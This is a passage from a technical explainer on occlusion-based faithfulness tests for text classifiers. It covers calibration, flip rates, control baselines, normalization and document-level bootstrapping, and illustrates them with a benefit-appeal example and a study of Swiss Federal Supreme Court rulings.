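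The guarantee about signs fails with three labels. Suppose the confidences are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 before a removal, and 0.61, 0.195 and 0.195 after it. Confidence in the first label rises slightly, but at a temperature of 2 it falls from 0.52 to 0.47. Temperature scaling still can't change the predicted label, because dividing all the logits by one positive number keeps them in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this property. An older method, Platt scaling, also adds a constant, which can create flips. For example, subtracting 0.5 from the log-odds would lower the benefit appeal's final confidence from 0.60 to 0.48.

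Calibration may also fail on occluded documents. Guo and colleagues assume that the documents used to choose *T* are like those on which the classifier will run, but a developer normally chooses *T* on full documents. Even a classifier that is well calibrated on those may be overconfident when sentences are missing, so a confidence of 0.60 on the shortened appeal doesn't mean that 60% of such appeals deserve approval.

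### Supports, neutral or opposes

Some tests use only the sign of the confidence change. *From Occlusion to Transparency* (Baumgartner, 2022), a thesis on Swiss court rulings, compared the effect of removing each sentence with an expert's label for it. A sentence counted as supporting the judgment if removing it lowered the classifier's confidence, opposing if removing it raised confidence, and neutral if confidence stayed the same. The underlying score is negative when confidence falls, whereas in ERASER it is positive.

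The thesis applies temperature scaling before scoring the changes in confidence, but its printed code fits the temperature to the classifier's own predictions instead of the true outcomes. Because a classifier always agrees with its own predictions, the best-fitting temperature is then zero, as Mattei and Loureiro show. A temperature of zero would make every prediction completely certain, so the sizes of the changes are unreliable as calibrated values. Their signs would be the same at any positive temperature, as long as the full and shortened texts shared it.

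A more serious problem is that a sentence counts as neutral only if removing it leaves the classifier's confidence exactly unchanged. A neural network's confidence almost always changes at least slightly when a sentence is removed, so nearly every sentence that the expert considers neutral will count as an error. Suppose the expert marks sentences 3 and 7 of the benefit appeal as supporting approval, sentence 6 as opposing it, and the other seven as neutral. If a classifier responded correctly to sentences 3, 6 and 7, and its confidence changed slightly, by at most 0.001, when each of the others was removed, it would agree with the expert on only three of the ten sentences.

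Baumgartner gives partial credit for errors. If a sentence's sign doesn't match the expert's label, its score is its average similarity to the sentences that have the label the sign implies. A language model computes the similarity from the meaning of the words. But sentences from the same case tend to resemble each other, whatever their legal role, so this method rewards some errors for reasons unrelated to the classifier's use of evidence.

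A tolerance band is a simpler solution. The tester counts a sentence as supporting or opposing only if removing it changes confidence by more than δ, and otherwise as neutral. With δ at 0.02, sentences 3 and 7 would count as supporting approval, since removing them one at a time lowers confidence by 0.04 and 0.05. A sentence whose removal changes confidence by 0.01 would be neutral.

The tester should choose the band's width, δ, from data, for example by removing single unmarked sentences from a separate set of documents and taking the δ that covers 95% of the changes. Choosing δ on the test documents would guarantee good agreement on neutral sentences. It is also better to set the band in log-odds, because a 0.02 change in confidence changes the odds much more at 0.99 than at 0.60.

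Results should be reported separately for each label, even with a sensible band. In the benefit appeal, a band wide enough to count every sentence as neutral would produce agreement with the expert on seven sentences out of ten. Wrong predictions also need separate treatment, because the sign of the confidence change refers to the classifier's prediction, while the expert's label refers to the court's decision.

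### Counting label flips

The flip rate is the share of documents whose predicted label changes after the removal. It is easy to understand and doesn't require access to the classifier's probabilities, but it leaves out the direction of the flips. Suppose removing the rationale flips 20 of 100 predictions, 15 from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The flip rate is 20%, but accuracy falls by 10 points.

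The tester should also report which label the predictions flip to. If three quarters of the training cases ended in dismissal, as in the Swiss data Baumgartner used, a classifier may predict "dismissed" whenever it lacks information. Removing evidence would then flip many approvals and few dismissals, even if the classifier relied on the evidence equally for both.

A flip rate needs to be compared with the rate for another removal, and the comparison is more informative when both removals are tested separately on each document. Serrano and Smith made this comparison for attention weights, though they removed items from a late layer of the network rather than words from the text. On one of their four datasets, removing only the item with the highest weight flipped the prediction in 8.7% of documents where removing a random item did not, and the reverse happened in 1.3%. Neither removal flipped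 the prediction in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. A tester can make the same comparison for expert marks by counting the documents whose prediction flips only when the marked sentences are removed and those whose prediction flips only when similar unmarked sentences are removed.

Another score is the share of a document's words that must be deleted before the predicted label changes. When Nguyen deleted the most important words in a film review first, the neural network changed its prediction after about 6% of the words were removed, compared with 68% when she deleted words in random order. For newsgroup posts, the figures were 22% with the best ranking and 89% in random order. Nguyen suggests that a few words can determine the sentiment of a review, while evidence about a topic is spread over more of the text. The score therefore depends on the task as well as the quality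 of the ranking.

Serrano and Smith found that flips often came late. For some of their networks, the median document lost nearly all its items before the prediction changed. Some documents never flipped, because the network predicted the same label even when it received an empty vector in place of the document, and the researchers excluded these. In a test with expert marks, excluding such documents would bias the sample, since most of them would have the classifier's default label. Many other documents, like the benefit appeal, would also keep their label after losing every marked sentence. It is safer to keep all the documents and report the share that has flipped after each removal.

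Serrano and Smith warn that with many labels, almost any change might cause a flip, which makes flips too coarse a signal. If a classifier chooses among 100 legal topics and its top two labels have confidences of 0.21 and 0.20, a trivial edit can reverse their order.

### The right answer once the evidence is gone

A flip is usually taken as a sign that the classifier used the evidence, but the new label may be right or wrong for the shortened text. Without sentences 3 and 7, the benefit appeal contains no medical finding in the claimant's favor, and sentence 6 still mentions a report on the office's side. A tribunal that requires claimants to prove their case would probably dismiss it. If so, "dismissed" is the right label, and a classifier that still predicts "approved" at 0.60 is wrong. In a case with a second medical report, "approved" might still be right.

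The text left after occlusion often doesn't settle which label is correct. A classifier with only two labels can express this only through a confidence close to the share of similar cases that end in approval. The expert should therefore read each shortened document and decide whether the original label still holds, another label is now correct, or the text is insufficient. The tester can then score the new prediction against the expert's judgment instead of counting every flip as a success.

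Fact checking avoids part of the difficulty because many of its datasets have a label for insufficient evidence. Given a claim and some evidence, the classifier outputs "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) used the last label to test whether classifiers detect when evidence is missing.

They trained three language models of the time, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, separately on FEVER and two other datasets of claims. VitaminC pairs similar claims with slightly different evidence, and HoVer requires facts from several articles. HoVer has no separate label for insufficient evidence and combines it with refuted claims under "not supported". A flip to that label is thus weaker proof that the model noticed a gap. The experiment had four steps:

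1. The researchers selected test examples that all three models had classified correctly with the full evidence.
2. They removed either a whole sentence or an optional part of one, such as a date, an adjective or a subordinate clause. A grammar program chose parts whose removal would leave a fluent sentence.
3. They sampled 1,000 altered examples that all three models still considered sufficient, 1,000 that all three considered insufficient, and 1,000 on which the models disagreed.
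4. Three crowd workers per example judged whether the remaining evidence was enough. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81.

One claim is that North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. The evidence describes it as a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976". Deleting that clause leaves a normal sentence that neither supports nor refutes the claim, so the right answer changes from "refutes" to "not enough information".

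When all three models changed their answer to "not enough information", the crowd workers agreed that the evidence was insufficient in 972 of 1,000 cases. When all three kept their original answer, the workers still judged the evidence insufficient in 430 of 1,000. When the models split, the evidence was insufficient in 823 cases. A change to "not enough information" was therefore a reliable sign of missing evidence, but an unchanged answer did little to show that the remaining evidence was adequate.

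| What the researchers removed | Insufficient cases among 200 that all three models accepted |
|---|---|
| Sentences, HoVer | 156 |
| Sentences, FEVER | 119 |
| Parts of sentences, HoVer | 55 |
| Parts of sentences, FEVER | 51 |
| Parts of sentences, VitaminC | 49 |

Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models did worse with missing sentences because they are poor at combining facts from several sentences. Base rates probably matter too, since an adjective or a date is often irrelevant to the claim, and a model that ignores its absence will often be right by luck. The samples also contain equal numbers of agreements and disagreements by design, so 43% is not the rate at which models overlook missing evidence in general.

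The models detected insufficient evidence in 63% of cases when a date was removed, but in only 21% when an adverb was. ALBERT was the best at detecting gaps and the worst at identifying when the remaining evidence was enough, while BERT showed the opposite pattern. Counting only missed gaps would have favored a model that answered "not enough information" too often. On the combined task, the models' F1 scores, averaged over the labels, ranged from 58 to 69 out of 100. All of them would have scored 100 on the same examples before the removals.

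To find the causes, the researchers gave the models the claims with no evidence. On the HoVer examples, BERT still treated 36% of the claims as having enough evidence, compared with 23% for RoBERTa and 14% for ALBERT. On the other two datasets, the share was below 4%. Some models seemed to rely on general knowledge, and some on how many words the claim and the evidence shared. A model's answer can therefore stay the same after evidence is removed because of the claim itself, the model's general knowledge or the wording of the remaining evidence.

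To train the models on incomplete evidence, the researchers removed parts of the evidence from training examples and labeled the result insufficient if both of the other models classified it that way. They also added an irrelevant sentence to complete evidence, keeping the original label, and used the irrelevant sentence alone as another example of insufficient evidence. This training raised F1 scores on the altered examples by 6 to 17 points without new human labels. F1 scores on ordinary examples did not fall, and rose by up to 2.6 points. A developer could train the benefit classifier in the same way if it had a third label for appeals that can't be decided from the text. Unlike the masked training described earlier, this would not teach the classifier to predict "approved" from whatever text was left.

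These models are old, but the problem has persisted. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which large models tended to answer rather than decline when the text they had was insufficient. It also notes that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

The way a tester creates the insufficient cases also affects the result. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) argues that this choice determines what one can say a model has learned. For example, when Atanasova and colleagues replaced the evidence with a passage about another claim, the models they had trained in the ordinary way recognized 70% to 98% of the cases as insufficient. Recognizing an unrelated passage is much easier than noticing that an otherwise suitable text is missing one relevant sentence, as an occlusion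 test requires.

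## Choosing baselines for the change

A confidence drop of 0.30 can be large or small. That depends on how much confidence the classifier loses when other text is missing, and on how much it could lose at all. Four runs of the benefit classifier supply the comparisons:

| Text given to the classifier | Confidence in "approved" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The full appeal | 0.90 | |
| Without marked sentences 3 and 7 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
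| Without two unmarked sentences | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| No text at all | 0.50 | 0.40 |

### The full text and the control removal

The tester compares every other run with the full text, so the full text has to be processed in exactly the same way. This is easy to get wrong with long documents because many classifiers read only the first 512 tokens. If the tester deletes a marked sentence near the beginning, later text that was previously cut off moves into range, and the change in confidence reflects both the deletion and the added text. The tester can avoid this by cutting the document to the classifier's limit before removing anything. If the output varies between identical runs, as it can when a language model samples its answers, the tester should also run the full text several times, because a drop smaller than that variation is not evidence that the deleted passage mattered.

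The control removal estimates how much confidence the classifier would lose if any similar text were missing. Subtracting that loss (0.03) from the drop for the marked sentences (0.30) leaves an excess drop of 0.27. Only this excess is evidence that the classifier relies on what the expert marked.

A good control resembles the rationale in everything except its content. If the rationale is two separate sentences, the control should be too, so that removing either one leaves two gaps. The control should have about as many words as the rationale, because longer removals do more damage. It should also come from similar positions, since a classifier may depend on the opening or the end of a document for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In the appeal, sentences 5 and 9 are a suitable control for the rationale in sentences 3 and 7. They total 19 words, compared with 21 for the rationale, and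 three sentences separate the members of each pair.

Sentence 6 favors refusal, so it is a poor control even if the expert left it unmarked. Removing opposing evidence would make the average control drop too small and the excess too large. Without sentence 6, seven sentences remain, which form 21 pairs, few enough to test all of them. The spread of the results is worth reporting as well as the average. If removing one control pair causes a drop of 0.20, the classifier may be using a shortcut in that pair, such as the name of the Northfield office.

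Researchers match their controls in different ways. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) compared rationales with random selections of the same total number of words, split into the dataset's average number of segments. *J-Miner* (2026) deleted words that a set of extracted rules identified as important and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words from the same text. The targeted deletions moved the classifier's output in the predicted direction more often than the random ones in all six tasks, by 6.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The random deletions could include some of the targeted words, which probably narrowed the gap.

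Most of an apparent effect can disappear when controls are matched more strictly. *They Are Not the Same* (2026) tested models that look for the parts of a conversation that explain a speaker's emotion. It paired each piece of real evidence with a passage that was not evidence but was similar in length, distance from the emotion and overlap in wording. The models scored the real evidence only 0.020 to 0.023 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. This experiment compared the passages' scores rather than the effects of removing them, but loosely matched controls in an occlusion test could also make an effect of position or wording look like reliance on evidence.

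A control can also lower accuracy itself. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) trained a classifier to use marked evidence alongside the passage it came from. Its accuracy was 65.3% with the correct evidence and 51.5% with random text of the same length, a gap of 13.8 points. But a classifier trained on the passage alone reached 61.9%, so the evidence added only 3.4 points. Most of the gap arose because the random text lowered the accuracy of a classifier that had been trained with relevant evidence. The same could happen if a tester replaced control sentences with filler. It is therefore important to report the marked and control drops separately, each measured from the full text, as well as the difference between them.

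### What random removal does in practice

ERASER's random baselines show how much the interpretation of a score can depend on the control. DeYoung and colleagues ranked words at random ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the drop in confidence, averaged over several amounts of deleted text.

| Dataset | Random words | Highest attention weights | Words chosen by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
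| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| e-SNLI | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.437 |
| Evidence Inference | −0.001 | −0.002 | 0.006 |

For the film reviews, LIME's excess over random removal is 0.129. Attention's raw score is also 0.129, but its excess is only 0.071. On FEVER, attention's drop of 0.037 is almost the same as the drop for random words, so the attention weights identified hardly any words that affected the classifier more than random ones did.

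Random removal lowered confidence far more in the study of human rights cases by Namazov and colleagues. They divided each drop in confidence by the drop from hiding all the text. Random selections scored 0.45 on this scale, so LIME's score of 0.46 was barely better than chance, and attention weights, at 0.42, were slightly worse. Only the higher scores, such as 0.78 for MaRC, indicate a clear effect.

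Even MaRC's excess of 0.33 is hard to interpret, because the methods selected different amounts of text and the researchers did not equalize the lengths for these scores. A method that removes more text tends to score higher, whatever it selects. Each method therefore needs its own random baseline that removes the same amount of text.

Changes in the labels also need a baseline. The same classifier's F1 score was 0.77 on full cases, 0.54 after random passages were removed, and 0.44 after the passages chosen by MaRC were removed. Reporting only 0.77 and 0.44 would suggest that the whole drop of 0.33 was due to the selected passages, although removing random passages lowered the score by 0.23.

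### Comparing label flips

Neither removal flips the prediction in the benefit appeal, so this document adds nothing to the excess flip rate, even though its excess drop in confidence is large. The tester calculates the excess flip rate over many documents by subtracting the flip rate for control removals from the flip rate for marked removals. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) examined judgments about whether conversations with a language model were unsafe. Targeted deletions changed 35.7% of the judgments and matched random deletions changed 11.0%, so the excess is 24.7 percentage points, about two thirds of the targeted rate.

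A random baseline should remove as many tokens from each document as the occlusion test does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts label changes after removals of several sizes and compares them with a random baseline that matches only the average number of removed tokens across the dataset. An individual text can therefore lose more or fewer tokens in the baseline than in the test. For example, removing 20 random tokens from every text would delete most of a short text but little of a long one, so label changes in short texts could dominate the baseline.

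When a classifier has a label for insufficient evidence, the labels it flips to can help show whether its flips are random. A fact-checker that loses its evidence should move from "supports" to "not enough information", not to "refutes". *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) found that direct switches between "supports" and "refutes" made up at most 2.98% of results on average, so arbitrary label changes can explain few of the flips there. A control removal is still needed, because removing irrelevant text might also move a classifier to "not enough information".

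### The empty input

With no text at all, the benefit classifier has a confidence of 0.50 in "approved". The null difference, the drop when all the text is removed, is therefore 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. Carton and colleagues use it to rescale both of their scores:

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference

normalized sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty rationale) / null difference

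Sufficiency here follows their version, where higher is better. The normalized comprehensiveness of sentences 3 and 7 is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75, so removing them lowers the classifier's confidence by three quarters as much as removing all the text. The control pair's normalized comprehensiveness is 0.03/0.40, or about 0.08. With only the marked sentences, the classifier's confidence was 0.82 and the sufficiency was 0.92. An empty rationale has a sufficiency of 0.60, so the normalized sufficiency is (0.92 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.80.

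Normalization matters most when the classifier has a default label. Suppose another benefit classifier predicts "dismissed" with a confidence of 0.85 when it receives no text, and 0.90 for a particular appeal. Removing all the text lowers its confidence by 0.05. If removing the marked evidence lowers it by 0.04, the raw drop looks negligible, but the normalized drop is 0.04/0.05, or 0.80.

Carton and colleagues found this problem in the Wikipedia comments, where "no attack" was the default label. Before normalization, the mostly empty rationales for "no attack" had higher sufficiency than those for attacks. After normalization, their sufficiency was much lower, and they were barely more informative than an empty text. A comment with no marks has a normalized score of exactly zero because its rationale is the empty input.

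In FEVER, removing the evidence had a larger effect for refuted claims than for supported ones before normalization, but the difference largely disappeared afterward. This suggests that it came from the classifier's tendency to predict "supports" by default, not from refuting evidence being more distinctive. In the film reviews and MultiRC, removing the evidence still had a larger effect for the negative label after normalization, which a default label cannot explain.

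Dividing by the null difference can distort scores when that difference is small. Carton and colleagues found very high normalized scores for a logistic regression on short film-review snippets because its confidence was often only between 0.5 and 0.7, so it had little room to fall. With a null difference of 0.01, a random change of 0.01 counts as a complete loss of confidence. Dividing the average drop by the average null difference is more stable than averaging the ratios. For example, if one document has a drop of 0.30 and a null difference of 0.40, and another has a drop of 0.03 and a null difference of 0.01, the two ratios are 0.75 and 3. They average 1.88, while the ratio of the averages is 0.80.

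The second document also shows that removing part of the text can lower confidence more than removing all of it, if what remains supports another label. If removing sentences 3 and 7 left only the office's side of the appeal, confidence in "approved" could fall to 0.30, a normalized drop of 1.5. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports normalized scores as high as 187% for film-review snippets, because masking words in the right order pushed the model towards the opposite label. Carton and colleagues limit the score to 1, which hides such cases.

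The empty input is also the most extreme out-of-distribution input a tester can use. In the same experiments with masked language models, ordinary classifiers given only mask tokens did worse than a rule that always chose the most common label. Their confidence on such inputs may be an accident of training rather than a meaningful baseline. The tester should therefore also report the unnormalized drops and check whether an empty string and a row of mask tokens give similar results.

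### Why raw drops should not rank classifiers

Suppose a developer runs the same appeal through a second classifier:

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the full text | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Drop without the marked sentences | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Drop without the control sentences | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Excess drop | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Null difference | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Excess divided by null difference | 0.68 | 0.19 |

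The second classifier appears to rely more than the first on the expert's evidence when we compare raw drops in confidence, but less when we correct for either of two differences. Its confidence falls a lot whichever sentences are removed, and it can fall twice as far as the first classifier's.

The problem also affects sufficiency. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales had lower raw sufficiency for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests in five of six datasets, although RoBERTa was the most accurate of these classifiers. The simpler classifiers' confidence had less room to fall when most of the text was missing. Normalization removed the simpler classifiers' apparent advantage.

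Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show that models can receive different scores even when the explanations are perfect. In their example, each of two models computes a weighted sum of four inputs, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second, so the correct order of importance is known. Removing the inputs one by one in that order lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second model scores higher only because it relies more heavily on fewer inputs.

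Redundancy has a similar effect. In another of their examples, a model that needs only one input from each of two pairs can score at most 0.60, while a model that needs both inputs from each pair can score 0.925. A classifier that makes sensible use of repeated evidence in an appeal could therefore rank below one that fails whenever a single sentence is missing.

Edin and colleagues then measured these limits in real classifiers, using restaurant and business reviews of up to 12 words. The highest possible AOPC, the average drop over successive removals, was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa classifier and 0.8 for a BERT classifier. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible result for the first and a poor one for the second. They propose placing each score between the model's own limits:

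normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

Normalizing AOPC changed the order of the models much more than the order of explanation methods for a single model. The researchers compared the rankings before and after normalization with a rank correlation, in which 1 means an identical order. For comprehensiveness, the correlation was 0.25 to 0.93 for models, depending on the dataset, and 0.81 to 0.99 for explanation methods. The researchers also identified eleven published studies that compare models by unnormalized AOPC, including the one by Hase and colleagues.

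Finding the limits can take a lot of computation, because *N* words can be removed in *N*! orders. An approximate search took about ten minutes for one text of 512 tokens, and some datasets needed a far wider search. Removing whole sentences instead takes less computation. The ten sentences of the benefit appeal can be removed in 3,628,800 orders, but these produce only 1,024 different texts, so running the classifier 1,024 times gives all the confidences needed to find both limits.

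A test that removes the whole rationale at once doesn't need an order. The tester can instead compare the marked pair with every other pair in the appeal and report the share that cause a smaller drop. This share has the same meaning for every classifier, and with two labels, temperature scaling does not change it. It does not measure the size of the effect, so it should be reported alongside the excess drop. Even with these corrections, classifiers may react differently to unfamiliar text, which *Robust Infidelity* (2023) identifies as a root cause of misleading comparisons between models.

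### Resampling documents

A long judgment may provide hundreds of removals, but they all depend on the same facts, writing style and starting confidence. Treating them as independent makes the result look far more certain than it is. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an evaluation set of 17,942 rows was built from only nine sentences. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how the result might vary with new sentences. Resampling the nine sentences shows this, while resampling the rows would only show how the result might vary with more arrangements of the same nine.

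The design effect measures how much certainty such clustering costs. If each document provides *B* removals, and a share ρ of the total variation lies between documents, the variance of the average is larger than for independent removals by a factor of about

1 + ρ(*B* − 1)

If ρ is 0.1, the factor for the 190 pairs in a judgment with 20 marked sentences is 19.9, so those removals provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Adding documents is therefore usually better than adding removals. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example with 400 labeled texts, a score of 0.90 and the same ρ, where the margin of error is 0.043 with ten texts from each author and 0.093 with 50 from each.

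A bootstrap that resamples whole documents takes the clustering into account:

1. Calculate the excess drop for each document, averaging over its control removals.
2. Draw as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep all the removals from a document together.
3. Average the excess drops of the drawn documents.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages form the confidence interval.

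To compare two classifiers, the tester uses the same documents for both in each draw and records the difference. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) used this paired method for search queries. Because several queries shared a document, resampling them individually would have treated the sample as about three times its effective size.

A small example shows how the calculation works and where it fails. The tester removes the marked sentences and one matched control selection from each of six appeals:

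| Appeal | Marked drop | Control drop | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.02 |

The average excess is 0.11. The bootstrap gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.19, which excludes zero.

A permutation test is more conservative. If the marked sentences mattered no more than the controls, swapping the two drops within any appeal would make no difference, so each excess would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Six appeals have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of signs. Only the observed combination and the one in which the sixth excess is also positive give an average of 0.11 or more. Two others give −0.11 or less. The probability of an average at least this far from zero in either direction is therefore 4/64, or about 0.06, which is above the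 usual threshold of 0.05.

The bootstrap interval is too narrow because six documents represent the variation between appeals poorly. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per author, a bootstrap that resampled authors produced 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 authors. Methods that ignored authorship did much worse, and the intervals from one standard formula contained the true value only about 65% of the time. Resampling the texts within each drawn author, in addition to the authors, improved the result. In an occlusion test, that extra step suits randomly chosen controls but not the marked sentences, because the expert has fixed them.

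Very small samples cannot give a conclusive result. With five documents, even if all five excesses are positive, the two-sided probability is 2/32, or 0.06. A narrow interval doesn't solve this. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) reports narrow intervals from five datasets and warns that they reflect how similar those datasets were rather than a large effective sample.

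Ranking classifiers takes more documents than detecting an effect, because the differences between classifiers are usually smaller than the effect itself. Suppose the true average excess is 0.05 higher for one classifier, and the difference varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, a tester using ten documents will rank the classifiers in the wrong order about 15% of the time, and one using 50 about 1%. The tester would need about 70 documents for an 80% chance that the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

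With enough documents, rankings can be stable even when the removals or comparisons are clustered. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on research proposals grouped into 200 sets by shared background literature. Resampling whole sets made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the models' ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples.

The number of documents alone doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) scored explanations on 100 questions. One model scored 0.78 without any intervention (interval 0.61 to 0.96) and 0.89 with the best method (interval 0.72 to 1.06). These intervals are wide and overlap, so they leave open whether the method improved the score. Both scores come from the same questions, so an interval for the per-question difference would be a better test and could be much narrower.

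## A complete test on Swiss court rulings

Santosh and colleagues ran every step of an occlusion test on real documents, from marking the evidence to scoring the change in confidence. Their study builds on Baumgartner's thesis, for which Baumgartner organized the marking and ran the first version of the test. The classifiers receive only the facts section of a ruling by Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and predict whether the court approved or dismissed the appeal. An appeal counts as approved if the court granted any part of it.

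The full collection contains about 85,000 rulings from 2000 to 2020, roughly 50,000 in German, 31,000 in French and 4,000 in Italian. Each ruling exists in only one language. Rulings up to 2014 are used for training the classifiers, those from 2015 and 2016 for adjusting the training, and those from 2017 to 2020 for testing.

### How the experts marked the rulings

Baumgartner picked 108 rulings from 2015 to 2020, planning for one approved and one dismissed appeal in each of criminal, civil and social law for each language and year. The experts could set a case aside, and they usually did so when the facts had nothing to do with the decision. In one such case, the court had dismissed the appeal because the appellant hadn't argued the point sufficiently in the notice of appeal. Leaving these cases out makes sense because they contain no evidence to mark. But the classifiers were trained on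 thousands of rulings that nobody had filtered this way, so some of the dismissals in their training data had no explanation in the text.

The experts were a lawyer and two master's-level law students. They marked sentences, or parts of sentences, as supporting or opposing the judgment, and left the rest as neutral. They could read the full ruling, including the court's reasoning, although the classifiers see only the facts. Santosh and colleagues give two reasons for this. The same fact can count for or against an outcome depending on how the court interpreted it, and an expert who already knew a case would otherwise have had an advantage.

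The drawback is that some marks depend more on the outcome than on the evidence. The experts reported that very similar sentences, usually near the end of the facts, could support the judgment in one case and oppose it in another, depending on the verdict. For example, in sentence 10 of the benefit appeal, the claimant asks for payment. An expert might mark this request as supporting the judgment if the appeal was approved and as opposing it if the appeal was dismissed. Nearly every appeal contains a request, so its presence gives a classifier no evidence for either side.

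All three experts marked the German rulings, but only one marked the French rulings and one marked nearly all the Italian rulings, so only the German marks allow a comparison between experts. Their average Jaccard similarity in the first round was 0.64 to 0.82, depending on the pair of experts. These figures average the scores for three kinds of marks: supporting sentences, opposing sentences and the name of the lower court. For opposing sentences, the similarity was only 0.14 to 0.55. For supporting sentences, the thesis reports exactly the same scores as for court names, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The scores are close to perfect, which is plausible for court names but not for legal evidence. If the row for supporting sentences is a copying error, the published averages count the court-name scores twice, and the experts' agreement on supporting sentences is unknown.

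After two rounds, one expert compared all the marks for each case, settled the conflicts and divided the neutral text into sentences. The final set has 38 German, 36 French and 34 Italian rulings.

### From 74 rulings to 28,331 shortened texts

Only 74 of the 108 rulings date from the test years: 27 German, 24 French and 23 Italian. Baumgartner deleted sentences from these without marking where they had been. She removed one, two, three or four sentences at a time, all with the same label, and tried every combination. Each number of sentences has its own test set. The facts sections average about 12 to 14 sentences, so removing four takes out roughly a third of a typical section.

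Niklaus and Baumgartner, in *OcclusionSwissJudgmentPrediction*, the released dataset, list 28,405 texts. Without the 74 complete ones, that leaves 28,331 shortened texts:

| Language | Rulings | Supporting text removed | Opposing text removed | Neutral text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27 | 1,243 | 201 | 11,124 |
| French | 24 | 2,467 | 64 | 3,811 |
| Italian | 23 | 203 | 63 | 9,155 |

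These totals are sums over the four test sets. A summary table in the 2024 study has larger totals for neutral text because it counts the removals of opposing text again. The mix of labels differs greatly between languages, which strongly affects the scores. Supporting text makes up 39% of the French removals, 10% of the German and 2% of the Italian.

### Six kinds of classifier

Santosh and colleagues tested six kinds of classifier. All of them split the text into up to four blocks of 512 tokens, turn each block into a vector with a BERT-style language model, and combine the vectors into a prediction. They differ in the language model and the training data:

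- **Separate, one-language:** a German, a French and an Italian language model, each trained on rulings in its own language.
- **Separate, multilingual:** one multilingual language model (XLM-R), trained three separate times, once per language.
- **Joint:** a single XLM-R classifier trained on the rulings in all three languages together.

Each kind comes in two versions, with and without machine translations of the other languages' rulings in the training data. This design comes from *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022). Translating every ruling into the other two languages tripled the joint training data from about 60,000 to 180,000 documents. Italian gained the most text by far, since it had only about 3,000 training rulings of its own.

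### Accuracy beside evidence scores

The researchers scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "approved" and "dismissed". Accuracy would be misleading because about 80% of appeals fail. A rule that always predicted "dismissed" would be about 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44.

For the evidence test, they labeled each removed text as supporting, opposing or neutral by the sign of the change in confidence, as Baumgartner had done. They then compared these labels with the experts' and calculated an F1 score for each label. The table shows macro-F1 on the full test set, followed by F1 for "supports" on the shortened texts.

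| Classifier | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, one-language | 69.08 / 15.10 | 71.78 / 40.24 | 67.82 / 11.24 |
| The same, with translations | 70.47 / 18.08 | 71.24 / 43.12 | 69.21 / 14.99 |
| Separate, multilingual | 67.92 / 17.46 | 69.24 / 42.77 | 65.28 / 13.48 |
| The same, with translations | 68.94 / 20.83 | 71.06 / 45.77 | 69.86 / 15.36 |
| Joint | 68.74 / 26.97 | 70.82 / 48.51 | 70.62 / 18.82 |
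| Joint, with translations | 70.58 / 21.95 | 71.62 / 45.73 | 71.18 / 19.68 |

Santosh and colleagues conclude, mainly from the last two rows, that better prediction doesn't necessarily come with better use of evidence. Adding translations to joint training raised the German prediction score (macro-F1) from 68.74 to 70.58 but lowered the evidence score (F1 for "supports") from 26.97 to 21.95. In French, the prediction score rose by 0.80 and the evidence score fell by 2.78. In Italian, both rose, by 0.56 and 0.86 respectively.

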